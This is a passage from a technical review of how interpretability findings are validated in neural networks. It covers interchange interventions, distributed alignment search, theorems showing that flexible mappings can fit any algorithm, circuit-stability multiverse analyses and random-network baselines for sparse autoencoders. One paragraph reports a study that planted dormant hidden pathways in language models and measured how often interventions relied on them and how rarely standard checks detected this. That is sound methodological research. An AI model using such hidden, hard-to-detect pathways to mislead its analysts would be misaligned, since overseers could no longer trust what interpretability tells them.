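| All activations in the layer 8 block | −8% | – |
| A learned direction in that block | 46.7% | 13.5% |
| A learned direction in the running total passed between layers | 140.7% | 127.5% |

They concluded that the direction in the block was largely an illusion, and that the one in the running total was genuine.

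Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, objected that the good direction in the copying network also fails the test. Removing the disconnected part of the third unit's direction leaves only 20% of its effect, so patching from 5 into 1 gives 1.8. But this assumes the remaining direction keeps its shortened length. Rescaling it to length 1, as Makelov and colleagues' formula for a patch assumes, gives 5 again. Rescaling the supposedly illusory direction also gives 5, so the copying network can't show whether the test works. Makelov and colleagues had already called the distinction between good and bad directions artificial in this example, because rotating the hidden layer's coordinates swaps them.

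Wu and colleagues also objected to Makelov and colleagues' experiments. The learned direction in the block changed GPT-2's answer only 4.2% of the time, which Wu and colleagues saw as a failure to find any structure. Makelov and colleagues had argued that the lead is a better measure, since several parts normally share a signal and three shifts of this size would change the answer. In a separate experiment on factual recall, Makelov and colleagues had trained each direction on one pair of facts and tested it on the same pair. Wu and colleagues rightly objected that such a direction probably would not work for any other pair. The two groups largely agreed about the name task. Wu and colleagues also found the signal in the running total, where DAS reached an IIA of 70%, compared with 4% in the block. The groups disagreed mainly about whether to call it an "illusion" when a patch works through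 a dormant direction, which Wu and colleagues regard as an ordinary feature of distributed representations.

Later work examines more broadly whether an intervention creates states that the network never enters by itself. Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show how easily this happens. Suppose a network's natural activations fill a disc of radius 1 centred on the origin. Taking the first coordinate from the point (1, 0) and the second from (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside the disc. The displacement is harmless if it has no effect on later layers, and "pernicious" if it activates a hidden pathway. Whether it is harmless can depend on the claim being tested, since a change that does not affect the output may still mislead someone studying an intermediate step.

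In *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, Liu and Chen (2026) measured this danger by planting hidden pathways in four language models with up to 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt, so they could switch them off to see which interventions had relied on them. On a task that required choosing "he" or "she", 81 to 100% of DAS's successes came mainly through the planted pathway for most kinds of pathway present during training. On subject–verb agreement, where the natural signal is strong, DAS in GPT-2 mostly did not use the pathways. Measuring how unusual the patched activations looked did not help detect reliance on the pathways in the pronoun task, because interventions that succeeded through them tended to look more natural than genuine ones.

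Checking neurons later in the network worked better. Liu and Chen kept each later neuron within the range it has on natural runs with the same answer, and measured how much of the model's preference disappeared. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful standard interventions depended heavily on out-of-range activity. In Qwen2.5-7B, no standard interventions did, but about 30% of successes on subject–verb agreement did when the researchers barred DAS from the most obvious directions. On planted pathways, the same check caught 80 to 94% of the successes that pushed individual neurons out of range, but at most 2.6% of those that used unusual combinations of normal values. Hidden pathways that push individual neurons out of range therefore seem rare in ordinary use, but nobody knows how common the ones that use unusual combinations are.

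Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, propose a simpler control: patching the whole state at the same place. Nothing about this patch is learned, so its effect comes from the network. They prove that if an analyst splits a state into perpendicular parts, the parts' effects add up approximately to the effect of the whole. A part can therefore have a larger effect than the whole only if the rest has an opposing effect. In Qwen2.5-0.5B, on film reviews, a direction learned by DAS just before the output moved the answer three times as far as the whole state did, so the rest must have contributed roughly −2 times the whole effect. Most of the excess disappeared when Tanyel and Ayvaz changed only the training objective, so that DAS was trained to match the network's own effect instead of producing the largest possible one. Makelov and colleagues' results already included this control.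 Patching the entire block had moved the answer slightly the wrong way, which was a reason to distrust a direction inside it that seemed to account for 46.7%.

### Predicting downstream quantities

A patch that produces the right answer shows how a part can affect the output, but several explanations of what the part does may predict the same answer. Hu and colleagues advise stating the operation the part supposedly performs, then working out which later quantities should change, when and how, and which should stay the same.

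In the sorting example, after the tester overwrote an item with a 9, insertion sort passed through 1 9 4 5 3 and finished with 1 3 9 4 5. An analyst who believes that a network runs insertion sort should predict both lists before intervening. If the final list matches the prediction but the intermediate list never appears, either the network computed the result another way or the mapping for that step is wrong.

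Makelov and colleagues' evidence for the genuine direction in GPT-2 includes a test of this kind. Earlier work had suggested that a signal about the order of the two names determines which name the name mover heads attend to. They used the heads' attention scores, not the model's final answers, to calculate the direction in the running total that would shift those heads' attention most strongly from one name to the other. Patching along that direction cut the right name's lead by 111.5%, enough to reverse it on average. This result is better evidence about the signal's role than the larger effect of the learned direction, because DAS had trained the learned direction to change the answer.

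An analyst can know what each part of a network does without knowing how the parts depend on one another. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on a brain area that mice use to plan movements, which has one half in each hemisphere. Activity there predicts the coming movement. That activity might depend on each half separately, exist as two redundant copies, or require both halves together. When researchers briefly silenced one half, its activity was disrupted but soon returned to its earlier pattern. When they silenced both, the activity did not recover before the movement was due. The results suggest that either half can maintain the plan and that the connection between them lets one restore the other. An analyst could run a similar test on two groups of neurons in a network that each seem sufficient, by disabling them one at a time and then together, and measuring a later activation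 that both supposedly feed.

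## Limiting how an algorithm may be matched to a network

An analyst must decide which activations in a network hold "the second item of the list" before overwriting it. If the rule for choosing those activations is loose enough, the experiment can succeed no matter how the network works.

### Causal abstraction and a worked score

Researchers usually judge a match between algorithm and network by a standard called causal abstraction. An analyst can overwrite some activations, run the network, and then translate the resulting state into values of the algorithm's variables. Or they can translate the intervention first, and run the algorithm with the corresponding variable overwritten. The algorithm is a causal abstraction of the network if the two procedures always give the same result. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write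 this condition as:

τ(Run(L<sub>i</sub>)) = Run(H<sub>ω(i)</sub>)

L is the network, i is an intervention on it, and H is the algorithm. The function τ translates states, and ω translates interventions.

Suppose a network adds three digits, a, b and c. It has two hidden units, one holding a and the other holding b + c, and it outputs their sum. A left-first algorithm calculates S = a + b and then adds c. A right-first algorithm calculates T = b + c and then adds a. Both always give the right sum, so they are rival mechanisms.

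An analyst who believes in the left-first algorithm matches S to the first hidden unit and tries five interchange interventions. In each, S and the first unit take their values from a source input, and everything else comes from a base input.

| Base | Source | Algorithm's output | Network's output | Same? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 2, 3 | 4, 5, 7 | 9 + 3 = 12 | 4 + 5 = 9 | No |
| 1, 2, 3 | 4, 2, 7 | 6 + 3 = 9 | 4 + 5 = 9 | Yes |
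| 5, 1, 0 | 2, 4, 7 | 6 + 0 = 6 | 2 + 1 = 3 | No |
| 3, 3, 3 | 0, 3, 8 | 3 + 3 = 6 | 0 + 6 = 6 | Yes |
| 2, 0, 4 | 6, 1, 1 | 7 + 4 = 11 | 6 + 4 = 10 | No |

The two outputs agree in 2 of the 5 rows, so the interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is 40%. If the analyst instead matches T to the second unit, the same five pairs of inputs give an IIA of 100%. In the first row, for example, both outputs are then 1 + 12 = 13.

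The left-first algorithm got two rows right only because the base and source had the same middle digit. With five pairs of that kind it would have scored 100%, so an IIA score means little unless the analyst also reports how they chose the inputs. The score also needs to be compared with chance, because guessing can get about half the interventions right on a yes-or-no task.

Trained networks rarely keep each variable in its own units. Distributed alignment search (DAS) therefore applies a reversible mapping, originally a rotation, to a layer's activations, swaps some of the resulting coordinates, and converts them back. Geiger and colleagues report that a rotation revealed the algorithm's variables in a network that judged whether two pairs of objects were alike, although researchers could not match those variables to sets of units. *When Do Learned Blocks Preserve Causal Meaning?* (2026)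 points out that agreement under interventions does not by itself show where a network represents each variable; that information comes from the mapping.

### A proof that some mapping always works

Nothing in the definition of causal abstraction requires a rotation. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved that if analysts may use any reversible function of each layer, then every algorithm that solves a task is a causal abstraction of every network that meets five conditions:

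1. Someone could list the possible inputs one by one, even if the list never ended. This is true of texts and digital images.
2. Different inputs produce different activations in every layer, so no layer loses information about the input. Sutter and colleagues proved that randomly initialised transformers almost certainly meet this condition, if their numbers have unlimited precision.
3. In every layer, for each possible output, some setting of the activations would make the network produce it. Language models with large vocabularies could fail this condition in theory, but seem to meet it in practice.
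4. The network is big enough to have a neuron for each of the algorithm's variables, in the right order, and at least one spare neuron in every layer.
5. The network gives the right output for every input.

The adding network doesn't meet the second condition. The inputs 1, 2, 3 and 1, 3, 2 both produce the activations 1 and 5, although a + b is 3 for the first and 4 for the second, so no mapping can recover S from the activations. The network would meet the condition if it had a third hidden unit that held b, even if that unit had no connection to the output.

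The proof constructs the mapping as a kind of lookup table. The mapping gives each hidden state that an input can produce a set of coordinates, and the value of any one coordinate identifies the whole state. One coordinate can therefore stand for S, because the table can list a + b next to each of that coordinate's values. Suppose the analyst moves this coordinate from the source 4, 5, 7 into the base 1, 2, 3. No input produces the resulting combination of values, so the mapping can convert it into any unused setting of the activations. The combination identifies both inputs, and so determines the left-first algorithm's answer, which is 12. The mapping therefore converts the combination into a setting that makes the network output 12.

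The third condition guarantees that such a setting exists. Small changes to the activations don't change the network's answer, so infinitely many other settings give the same answer, enough to give every combination its own setting and keep the mapping reversible. The same construction works for any other intermediate variable in an algorithm that gets the sums right. The patched network produces the output the algorithm requires because whoever built the mapping used the algorithm to build it.

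The theorem covers only interventions that use values some input would produce, the kind of intervention analysts normally make. It also doesn't show that anyone could find such a mapping from a limited number of examples. Sutter and colleagues describe their construction as a form of extreme overfitting.

### Perfect scores in untrained networks

They then tested whether powerful mappings could be learned in practice, using reversible neural networks. In the first task, a small network received two pairs of vectors and had to output true if the vectors were equal in both pairs or in neither, and false otherwise. With rotations, the IIA of an algorithm that checks each pair for equality dropped substantially in the third layer. With the non-linear mappings, it was close to perfect in every layer. Even when the network's weights were random, the most complex mapping achieved an IIA of over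 80%.

The second task was the name task, which used sentences like the one about Mary and John. The proposed algorithm had one intermediate variable, which recorded whether the names came in the order ABAB or ABBA. In untrained Pythia models of four sizes, from 31 million to 410 million parameters, the non-linear mappings reached an IIA of 100%. These models could not do the task, so they don't meet the fifth condition and the theorem doesn't apply to them. The mapping must have learned to do much of the task itself. It could also align the algorithm, though less accurately, with fully trained models of 31 and 70 million parameters, which never learned the task.

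A third experiment is the most worrying for anyone comparing rival mechanisms, because the researchers knew which algorithm was right. Networks had to compute "(P and Q) or (Q and R)", where P, Q and R each state that two vectors are equal. One algorithm calculates "P and Q" and "Q and R", then checks whether either is true. Its rival calculates "Q" and "P or R", then checks whether both are true. The researchers first trained networks to hold the first algorithm's intermediate values in their second layer. With rotations in that layer, IIA was perfect for the first algorithm and about 75% for the rival. With non-linear mappings, the difference almost disappeared. When they trained networks on the rival instead, rotations gave an IIA of 100% for the rival and about 65% for the first algorithm, and non-linear mappings gave both a perfect score.

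The non-linear mappings did not always succeed. In the task with four vectors, accuracy stayed at about 50% for an algorithm whose only intermediate variable was a copy of the first vector. The mapping could exceed 99% on its training data with 1,000 examples but not with 1.28 million, so it probably lacked the capacity for the table that the proof describes. In practice, a mapping's size and how well it trains also limit it, whether or not the analyst intended them to.

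### Rocks, walls and neural networks

Philosophers raised a similar problem decades ago. In 1988 Hilary Putnam argued that an ordinary object such as a rock runs every simple program that takes no input. For example, a program might pass through the states A, B, A, B. Over four seconds, a rock passes through four slightly different physical states. If we label the first and third "A" and the second and fourth "B", the rock has run the program. John Searle wrote in 1992 that the wall behind him was running a word processor, because some pattern in the movement of its molecules would have the right structure.

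The mathematician Max Newman had made a more general point in 1928, against Bertrand Russell's view that people know only the structure of the physical world. Newman argued that, for any given structure, a collection with enough members has some relation with that structure. So if we know only that such a relation exists, we know little more than how many things there are. Worrall's structural realism faces the same difficulty unless it specifies which relations count.

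David Chalmers objected in 1996 that Putnam's labels fit only what the rock happened to do. He argued that the rock runs the program only if it would also have made the right transitions had it been in other states. He also required that a program's state have several components, each realised in a separate part of the object, with the right causal relations between them.

The mappings in the theorem resemble Putnam's labels, because both use a table that someone draws up to suit the program. The theorem also resembles Newman's argument, since the proof needs little more than enough distinct states. But the patched network does give the output that the algorithm requires, so it meets the requirement about unrealised situations, which the rock fails. Geiger and colleagues therefore regard the theorem as an even stronger argument than Putnam's. It is weaker in another way, because the network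 must already solve the task and preserve information about its inputs, while Putnam's argument requires neither of the rock.

Whether the theorem also holds under Chalmers's requirement of separate parts depends on what counts as a part. If parts must be groups of neurons, the requirement rules out most of these mappings, but also the rotations that researchers rely on. It rules out nothing if any coordinate of a reversible mapping can be a part.

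### Allowing only linear mappings

The most common restriction is to allow only linear mappings, such as rotations, in which each coordinate is a weighted sum of activations. The usual justification is that later layers can easily read a weighted sum. This restriction excludes many false matches. In the experiments with P, Q and R, it separated the two algorithms. In the largest Pythia model, the score for linear mappings rose during training roughly as the model's accuracy did, while an eight-layer non-linear mapping had a near-perfect score from the start.

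Allowing only linear mappings could exclude correct matches. Csordás and colleagues trained small recurrent networks to repeat sequences, and found that the direction of an activation vector stored the symbol while its size stored the position. No linear mapping separates the symbol from the position. Geiger and colleagues know of no pretrained large language model that stores a causal variable non-linearly. This gives some support for the restriction in language models, but doesn't justify assuming it for every network.

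A linear mapping can also make a wrong algorithm fit. For the adding network with the idle third unit that holds b, an analyst could use three coordinates: the first unit plus the third (a + b), the second minus the third (c), and the third alone (b). For the base 1, 2, 3, the units hold 1, 5 and 2, and the coordinates are 3, 3 and 2. Patching in a + b from the source 4, 5, 7 changes the first coordinate to 9. Converting back to units gives 7, 5 and 2, and the output is 7 + 5 = 12, as the left-first algorithm requires. This works for every pair of inputs, so IIA is 100%, although the network never adds a to b.

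No rotation can do this exactly, because rotations preserve lengths. But if the idle unit held ten times b, a rotation could move the output 99% of the way, to 11.94, which rounds to the right answer. Sun and Toneva's definition of a representation limits how far a linear mapping may stretch activations. Such a limit would therefore exclude the exact version of this trick but not the approximate one.

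In *Parasite Features*, Sutter, Yao and colleagues (2026) show that this happens in real language models. They fitted a mapping to Pythia-1b for an absurd grammar rule, under which male subjects take singular verbs and female subjects take plural ones ("The woman next to the counter are"). The mapping was a rotation followed by a linear adjustment of only two coordinates. On new sentences, patching in a subject's gender strongly shifted the model's preference between singular and plural verbs. The mapping had combined a direction that distinguishes male from female subjects with an unrelated one that controls the verb. The researchers call this combination a parasite feature. They prove that a suitable linear mapping exists if a network has one direction that separates the inputs and another that steers the output, and the inputs form tight enough groups. A similar result holds for rotations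 under stricter conditions.

The second example is harder to dismiss as contrived. Llama-3.1-8B gets over 99% of two-digit sums right, and a natural hypothesis is that it has a variable for carrying the one. Earlier researchers could not find this variable with rotations. The slightly more flexible mapping did find it, and patching "no carry" into 27 + 64 would change the answer from 91 to 81. But removing the two dimensions the mapping used lowered accuracy only from 99.1% to 98.8%, while removing random pairs left it at about 99.1%.

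This is weaker evidence than the grammar example, because carrying does affect the tens digit and other parts of the model may have compensated for the loss. A further control provides stronger evidence, because the researchers could use the same carry information to change the answer by amounts other than 10. The method would therefore also have supported a rule of arithmetic that is certainly wrong.

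### Complexity, new inputs and use

Another proposal is to allow any mapping but penalize complexity. Complexity does carry information, since in the largest Pythia model, mappings with one or two layers became perfect only as training advanced, unlike the eight-layer one. But nobody has a principled way to decide how much extra accuracy justifies an extra layer. Sutter and colleagues note that researchers who use probes argued over the same trade-off for years without settling it. A penalty would also do little against parasite features, which need only a small linear adjustment.

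Testing a mapping on new inputs is a good way to detect a lookup table if those inputs differ in whatever the mapping could have memorised. All the reported scores for mappings in untrained networks came from inputs held back from training, but in the name task the held-back sentences contained names already used in training. When the researchers tested with entirely different names, the non-linear mapping failed in the untrained 410-million-parameter model. In the trained model it stayed perfect, and the linear mapping also did reasonably well. New inputs cannot rule out the mapping in the adding network, because it works for all inputs.

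Geiger and colleagues suggest a more demanding version, in which the proposed algorithm helps predict what the network will do on new variants of the task, without any patching. They cite Huang and colleagues, who used variables found with linear mappings to predict how language models would handle such variants, for example prices in Turkish lira instead of Canadian dollars. A mapping that relies on an idle unit should be less useful here, because that unit doesn't affect whether the unpatched network succeeds or fails.

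One could also require each variable to represent something. Geiger and colleagues adopt an account on which an internal state represents a property if the state carries information about the property, the system uses that information for the task, and the state can misrepresent the property. The idle unit carries information about b, but the network doesn't use it, so the left-first mapping fails the second condition.

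However, Geiger and colleagues do not make representation a requirement for running an algorithm. They accept even unrestricted mappings as a minimal notion of implementation, because these mappings provide control over the network, at least in principle. They think such a mapping may still lack explanatory value, which depends on whether it helps predict unobserved behaviour. They also show that "use" can be interpreted broadly. In one of their examples, a circuit works out directly whether two pairs match, while an idle component checks the first pair. If interventions may rewire the circuit as well as change its values, the circuit implements the two-step algorithm and arguably uses the intermediate results.

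The minimal notion of a match is too weak to confirm a mechanism, because every rival satisfies it equally. Requiring that the network use the algorithm is more helpful, but only if the requirement covers what the network does when nobody is intervening. Analysts then need evidence from outside the mapping, such as the effect of removing the directions the mapping relies on.

### What to report about the mapping

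Since each restriction lets some false matches through, readers need to know how the analyst found the match as well as its score. A report should cover:

- the kind of mapping allowed, why it suits this network, and the IIA that simpler kinds achieved
- the layer, the number of coordinates patched, and how many other combinations the analyst tried
- how the analyst chose the pairs of inputs, what was new about the test inputs, and what score guessing would get
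- the IIA from the same search on a network with random weights, and for an algorithm that the network is known not to run
- what happens to ordinary performance when the analyst removes the directions that the mapping uses

The fourth item indicates how often the search produces a false match, which the likelihood ratio needs.

On the name task in the largest Pythia model, non-linear patches to half the dimensions of layer 12 gave perfect IIA on new names after training but failed before training. A linear mapping also did reasonably well after training. These results are evidence that training produced something that tracks the order of the names, regardless of which names are used. The experiment tested only one algorithm, so it doesn't rule out that the model uses a different one.

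## Checking that the explanation survives other analysts' choices

Even when an analyst reports how they found an explanation, readers can't tell whether someone who made other reasonable choices would have found the same thing. Two competent analysts who study the same behaviour in the same network should reach compatible, though not necessarily identical, explanations, because they are describing the same object. For example, "early layers contribute most to the behaviour" is compatible with "two heads in layer 2 contribute most", but not with "late layers contribute most". If the explanation depends on a setting that neither analyst had a reason to prefer, it partly reflects that setting rather than the network.

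Méloux, Portet and Peyrard (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation*, tested how much circuits depend on such settings in GPT-2 small and two versions of Llama-3.2-1B. In one task, the model had to name a year later than the one in the prompt. For the instruction-tuned Llama, one group of settings produced a circuit of 28 connections. Another group, which combined scores across prompts differently and replaced activations with different values, produced a circuit of 10. The two circuits shared only three connections. Each circuit's answers differed from the full model's on about a fifth of the prompts, so these rates gave no reason to prefer either circuit.

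The circuit a search finds also depends on the choice of prompts. In GPT-2 small, the standard deviation of a connection's exact effect across prompts was about half its average effect, and the fast approximations that most searches use were even noisier. Méloux and colleagues drew 100 new sets of prompts from the original set, allowing repeats, and searched for a circuit on each. They measured overlap by the Jaccard index, the number of connections two circuits share divided by the number that appear in either. The index averaged 0.56 over all models and tasks, and the Llama circuits varied more than those in GPT-2 small. Méloux and colleagues tentatively suggest calling a circuit stable only if this average is above 0.8.

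However, two circuits can share few connections and still support the same conclusion. A more direct test is to run the analysis under every defensible combination of settings and count how often the conclusion changes. Psychologists call this a multiverse analysis.

### Mahale's 15,840 analyses

*Explanation Multiplicity* (Mahale, 2026) did this for GPT-2 small on the name task (the sentences about Mary and John). It varied seven choices, and every option came from a published implementation.

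| Choice | Options | Pairs that still differ if all analysts choose alike |
|---|---|---|
| Metric for judging circuits | 4 | 59.4% |
| Method of ablation | 7 | 70.1% |
| Objective of the search | 7 | 70.2% |
| Threshold for accepting a circuit | 3 | 70.7% |
| Source of replacement activations | 4 | 70.9% |
| Wording of the prompts | 2 | 72.3% |
| Random sample of prompts | 5 | 73.1% |

Mahale planned 18,480 combinations, but one search objective crashed every time, which left 15,840. In 8,279 of these no circuit met the threshold, and the other 7,561 each gave a circuit. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU AI Act, which requires technical documentation for high-risk systems. The statement gave the part of the network that contributed most (early, middle or late layers) and whether the circuit had few, a moderate number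 or many components, so nine different statements were possible. Mahale did not use a language model to write them because the model's own variability would have added to the differences.

The flip rate F is the probability that two analyses picked at random give different statements:

F = 1 − Σ n<sub>c</sub>(n<sub>c</sub> − 1) / N(N − 1)

Here n<sub>c</sub> is the number of analyses that give statement c, N is the total number of analyses, and the sum runs over the statements. Suppose five of ten analyses point to early layers, three to late layers and two to middle layers. The ten analyses form 45 pairs. Ten of these pairs agree on early layers, three on late layers and one on middle layers, so 14 pairs agree and 31 differ. The flip rate is 31/45, or about 69%. The formula gives the same result, 1 − (20 + 6 + 2)/90.

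Mahale's flip rate was 73.2%. With nine statements and thousands of analyses, it could not have been much above 89%. The most common statement, that many components are involved and early layers contribute most, came from 41.1% of the analyses. The second most common, that few components are involved and late layers contribute most, came from 28.5%.

Mahale proposes a rule for deciding whether such a statement is fit to file. The company chooses a tolerance α, and the most common statement must account for at least 1 − α of the analyses. At 20%, the loosest tolerance Mahale considered, the threshold is 80%. The ten analyses in the example would fail because their most common statement accounts for 50% of them. In the real analyses, the figure was 41.1%, so they failed too. Even the coarsest kind of statement, which had only two possible values, reached 72.9%.

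Under this rule, a regulator doesn't have to decide which settings are right, but a company could satisfy it with a statement too vague to be wrong. The result also depends on which options the grid includes, because adding several similar options for one choice gives their shared answer more weight. Analyses can also agree because they share a mistake. The rule therefore works best as a minimum requirement for statements that are specific enough to be useful.

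### Circuits of ten connections and of ten thousand

Much of the disagreement came from comparing circuits of very different sizes. Mahale's accepted circuits ranged from 10 connections to 10,000, which is nearly a third of the 32,491 in the network. Analysts studying circuits that differ this much in size would be expected to describe the network differently. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the flip rate fell to 27.5%, a bigger drop than fixing any of the seven choices produced.

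That average covers circuits of many sizes, but agreement was best among those too large for a person to follow, which is a problem for anyone who wants a compact explanation. At the two largest sizes, 5,000 and 10,000 connections, all circuits of the same size led to the same statement. Between 10 and 2,000 connections, 34 to 58% of equal-sized pairs differed, depending on the size.

Mahale also compared the circuits with randomly chosen sets of connections. Before accounting for size, the random sets looked more consistent, with a flip rate of 67.7%, because any random set of 1,000 or more connections touches every component in the network and so gives the same statement. At equal sizes, the random sets had a flip rate of 42.3%, compared with 27.5% for the real circuits. The searches had therefore found something about the network, though they did not agree well enough on what it was.

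One metric, comprehensiveness, also supplied 52% of the statements instead of the planned 25%. It measures how much the output changes when a circuit is removed. It yielded a circuit in 3,947 of 3,960 analyses, while the other three metrics yielded none in 63 to 78% of theirs. The headline figures describe this uneven mix of metrics, but the mix did not create the problem, since the flip rate was still 59.4% with the metric held fixed.

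The largest gap in the evidence is that Mahale tested only one task on one model, which dates from 2019. Mahale registered a plan to repeat the study on Pythia-160m but had not done so when the paper came out in August 2026. Nobody knows whether the flip rate would be higher or lower in a current model.

### Different mechanisms or samples of one

Differences between circuits may matter less if the circuits are versions of one mechanism, and Makou and colleagues give the best reason to think they might be. When they repeated their searches for copying circuits on fresh samples of equally common words, only 21 to 27% of connections in their largest model appeared in all three circuits. Yet across their models, circuits did about as well on one another's test prompts as on their own, with accuracy between 99.0 and 101.7% of the original. A search may pick one of many subsets of connections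 that do the same job.

Mahale replies with a measurement of whether circuits succeed and fail on the same prompts. Two circuits agreed in this sense 60% of the time. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for chance:

kappa = (observed agreement − agreement expected by chance) / (1 − agreement expected by chance)

The agreement score is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement no better than chance. Here it was 0.015. The circuits got similar numbers of prompts right, but knowing which prompts one got right barely helped predict which the other got right. Mahale concludes that the circuits are not interchangeable.

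This reply is weaker than it looks. A third of the analyses produced circuits of only ten connections, and circuits of this size were right about 51% of the time. If "right" means preferring the correct name to the other one, that is no better than guessing, and comparing two circuits that can't do the task alone can't establish whether they share a mechanism for it. A circuit chosen because removing it harms performance may not be able to do the task alone. Kappa also stayed below 0.05 for larger circuits with accuracies of up to 95%, but imperfect copies of one mechanism could produce the same result if each lacked different parts and so made different mistakes.

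In the four larger models that Makou and colleagues studied, their circuits were right on 88 to 96% of prompts on average, and pairs of circuits agreed on 78 to 93%. If their mistakes were unrelated, circuits with those accuracies would agree on about 79 to 92%. The circuits' kappa must therefore also have been close to zero, although they passed every test of interchangeability the researchers tried. To settle the matter for Mahale's circuits, someone would have to look for a shared core or check whether connections found under one setting improve a circuit found under another.

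Even if the objection is correct and all the circuits sample one mechanism, that doesn't justify a statement based on only one circuit. Someone who reads that early layers contribute most will draw conclusions about early layers, but would have drawn them about late layers from another analyst's circuit. An analyst who accepts the objection should describe what the circuits have in common.

### One wiring diagram, fifty trained networks

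Mahale varied the analysis but kept the network fixed. *FlyHack* (Dhawan, 2026) also varied the network, using flyvis, a model of how fruit flies see motion. Anatomical maps of the fly's brain determine which of the model's 64 cell types connect to which, and training on video sets the 734 parameters that the maps don't specify. The model's creators released 50 trained versions, all with the same wiring.

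T4 and T5 cells, which respond to motion in particular directions, are central to the biological account. Dhawan silenced their output and checked whether each version still responded normally to eight clips of moving stripes. Forty versions responded normally to two clips or fewer, but two responded normally to six. The model's final stage takes input directly from these cells, so the loss of normal responses doesn't prove that the rest of the network depends on them. Still, an analyst who studied one of those two versions would have reached a different conclusion from most colleagues.

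Dhawan then looked for a small set of cell types that could keep T4 and T5 tuned to the right directions, and found one in 25 of the 50 versions. The pathway that anatomists consider responsible was enough by itself in only four versions, although in 35 it did better than all 20 random sets of the same size. When Dhawan also required response strength to stay within a factor of two of normal, only two of six successful sets still passed.

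The choice of intervention could produce a spurious explanation. In one experiment, Dhawan kept a few connections and replaced the current through every other connection with its average over the same clip. In 16 of 20 cases, a set of typically four or five connections seemed to reproduce the behaviour. Only three of those sets contained any route from the light-sensitive cells to the output. The averages had carried information about the clip into the network. When Dhawan set the other connections to zero instead, the same search found no working set of up to 60 connections in any of the ten versions tested.

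Listing cell types instead of connections also made the circuit look more extensive than it needed to be. In six versions, Dhawan turned the successful sets of cell types into lists of connections and removed the unnecessary ones. The network could do without 74 to 91% of the connections that the search had added.

When bright and dark swap at every step of a moving pattern, flies see the motion reverse. Up to 46 of the 50 versions showed the same reversal, depending on the pattern and its speed. But ordinary image-processing networks trained on the same task, without the fly's wiring, also showed it at some speeds. The illusion is therefore poor evidence that the wiring produces the behaviour. Dhawan concludes that researchers should name the family of models, the intervention, the unit of explanation and the trained version for which a mechanistic claim holds.

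### What the same method finds in a random network

An explanation can also survive every analyst's choices because the method would find it in any system. Researchers have tested this for sparse autoencoders, a popular tool. A sparse autoencoder is a second network that rewrites each activation vector as a combination of a few "features" from a long list. A language model then describes the texts that activate a feature, and the description scores highly if a language model can use it to predict which words activate that feature.

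In *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025) trained autoencoders on Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters, and on copies with random weights. In the larger models, descriptions of features from the random copies scored about as well as those from the trained ones, but the gap was wider in small models. When the researchers fed a trained model fresh random noise in place of each word, scores fell to about chance, so the method does not produce high scores in every case.

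The descriptions of the random networks may have been accurate, because a random network still passes on information about which word it received, and a feature that responds to one word is easy to describe. But the high score isn't evidence of something the network learned. Heap and colleagues did find a difference when they measured how many different words activated each feature. In later layers, features of trained models responded to a wider range of words, while those of random copies still responded to only one or a few.

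Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, randomised the autoencoder instead of the network. They froze parts of it at random values, or kept them close to those values during training. These versions scored 0.87 for interpretability, compared with 0.90 for normal autoencoders, and 0.73 for making targeted changes to a model's behaviour, compared with 0.72. Good scores are therefore weak evidence that an autoencoder has found the right features. The result doesn't show that normal autoencoders learn nothing, because the versions kept close to random values could still adjust somewhat. In artificial data built from 3,200 known features of varying frequency, three of four autoencoder designs recovered only 7 to 9% of the features, while accounting for about 71% of the variation in the data.

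*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* turns the comparison with random networks into a statistical test. For B randomised copies, the analyst calculates:

p = (1 + number of copies that score at least as well as the trained network) / (B + 1)

If none of 20 copies does as well, p is 1/21, or about 0.048. The copies need no training, so the test often takes little compute.

The test can show different things depending on which parts of the network the analyst randomises. The paper's example uses probes that predict the latitude and longitude of places from activations in Pythia-160m. The embeddings, the vectors that represent words before the first layer, already gave an R² of about 0.45. Randomising the layers but keeping the embeddings lowered this to about 0.38 by the last layer, whereas the trained layers raised it slightly. The trained network beat the randomised ones in the final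 layers, but an analyst who compared it only with guessing would have credited the layers with geographic information already in the embeddings.

For a circuit, the matching baseline is a random set of the same number of connections. Sets drawn from the whole network are easy to beat, and all 75 of Makou and colleagues' circuits did better than 100 of them. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (2026), a study of how models represent whether something is alive, used a stricter baseline. The researchers ranked connections by importance and compared the damage from removing the top 20 with the damage from removing each of 100 sets of 20 drawn from those ranked 21 to 200. None of these sets did as much damage in any of the models. This is good evidence that the top 20 matter more than the next 180, but it doesn't show what they compute.

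### A reporting procedure

Psychologists adopted pre-registration to keep analysts from acting like Mayo's marksman, who draws the target after shooting. Analysts who pre-register record their hypotheses, analysis and criteria for success, with a public timestamp, before seeing the results. Mahale did this and drafted two abstracts in advance, one for each possible outcome. Dhawan wrote down predictions but had no one outside the study timestamp them. One prediction was that at least 35 of the 50 fly models would respond as flies do to a stationary pattern of brightness gradients. Only three did for either version of the pattern, and Dhawan reported the failure.

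Pre-registration doesn't make a plan good. Mahale's planned comparison with random circuits was misleading because it mixed sizes, but Mahale reported it anyway and put the equal-size comparison beside it, so readers can see which analysis came first. Nor does exploratory work need to follow these rules, as *The Dead Salmons* accepts, since its purpose is to suggest hypotheses. An analyst who wants others to rely on a circuit could proceed as follows:

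1. **Pre-register the claim.** Publish the proposed mechanism, the settings to try, the rule for turning a circuit into a conclusion, and the result that would count as failure. For the sorting network, the conclusion might be "insertion sort", "selection sort" or "neither".
2. **Vary the choices.** Run every combination of settings that a competent analyst could defend, including fresh samples of prompts and, where possible, other training runs. Report the flip rate, the share of the commonest conclusion, and how many analyses under each setting produced no circuit. Give these figures separately for circuits of different sizes.
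3. **Compare with random circuits of the same size.** Draw some from connections that nearly made it into the circuit. Run the full search on randomised networks too.
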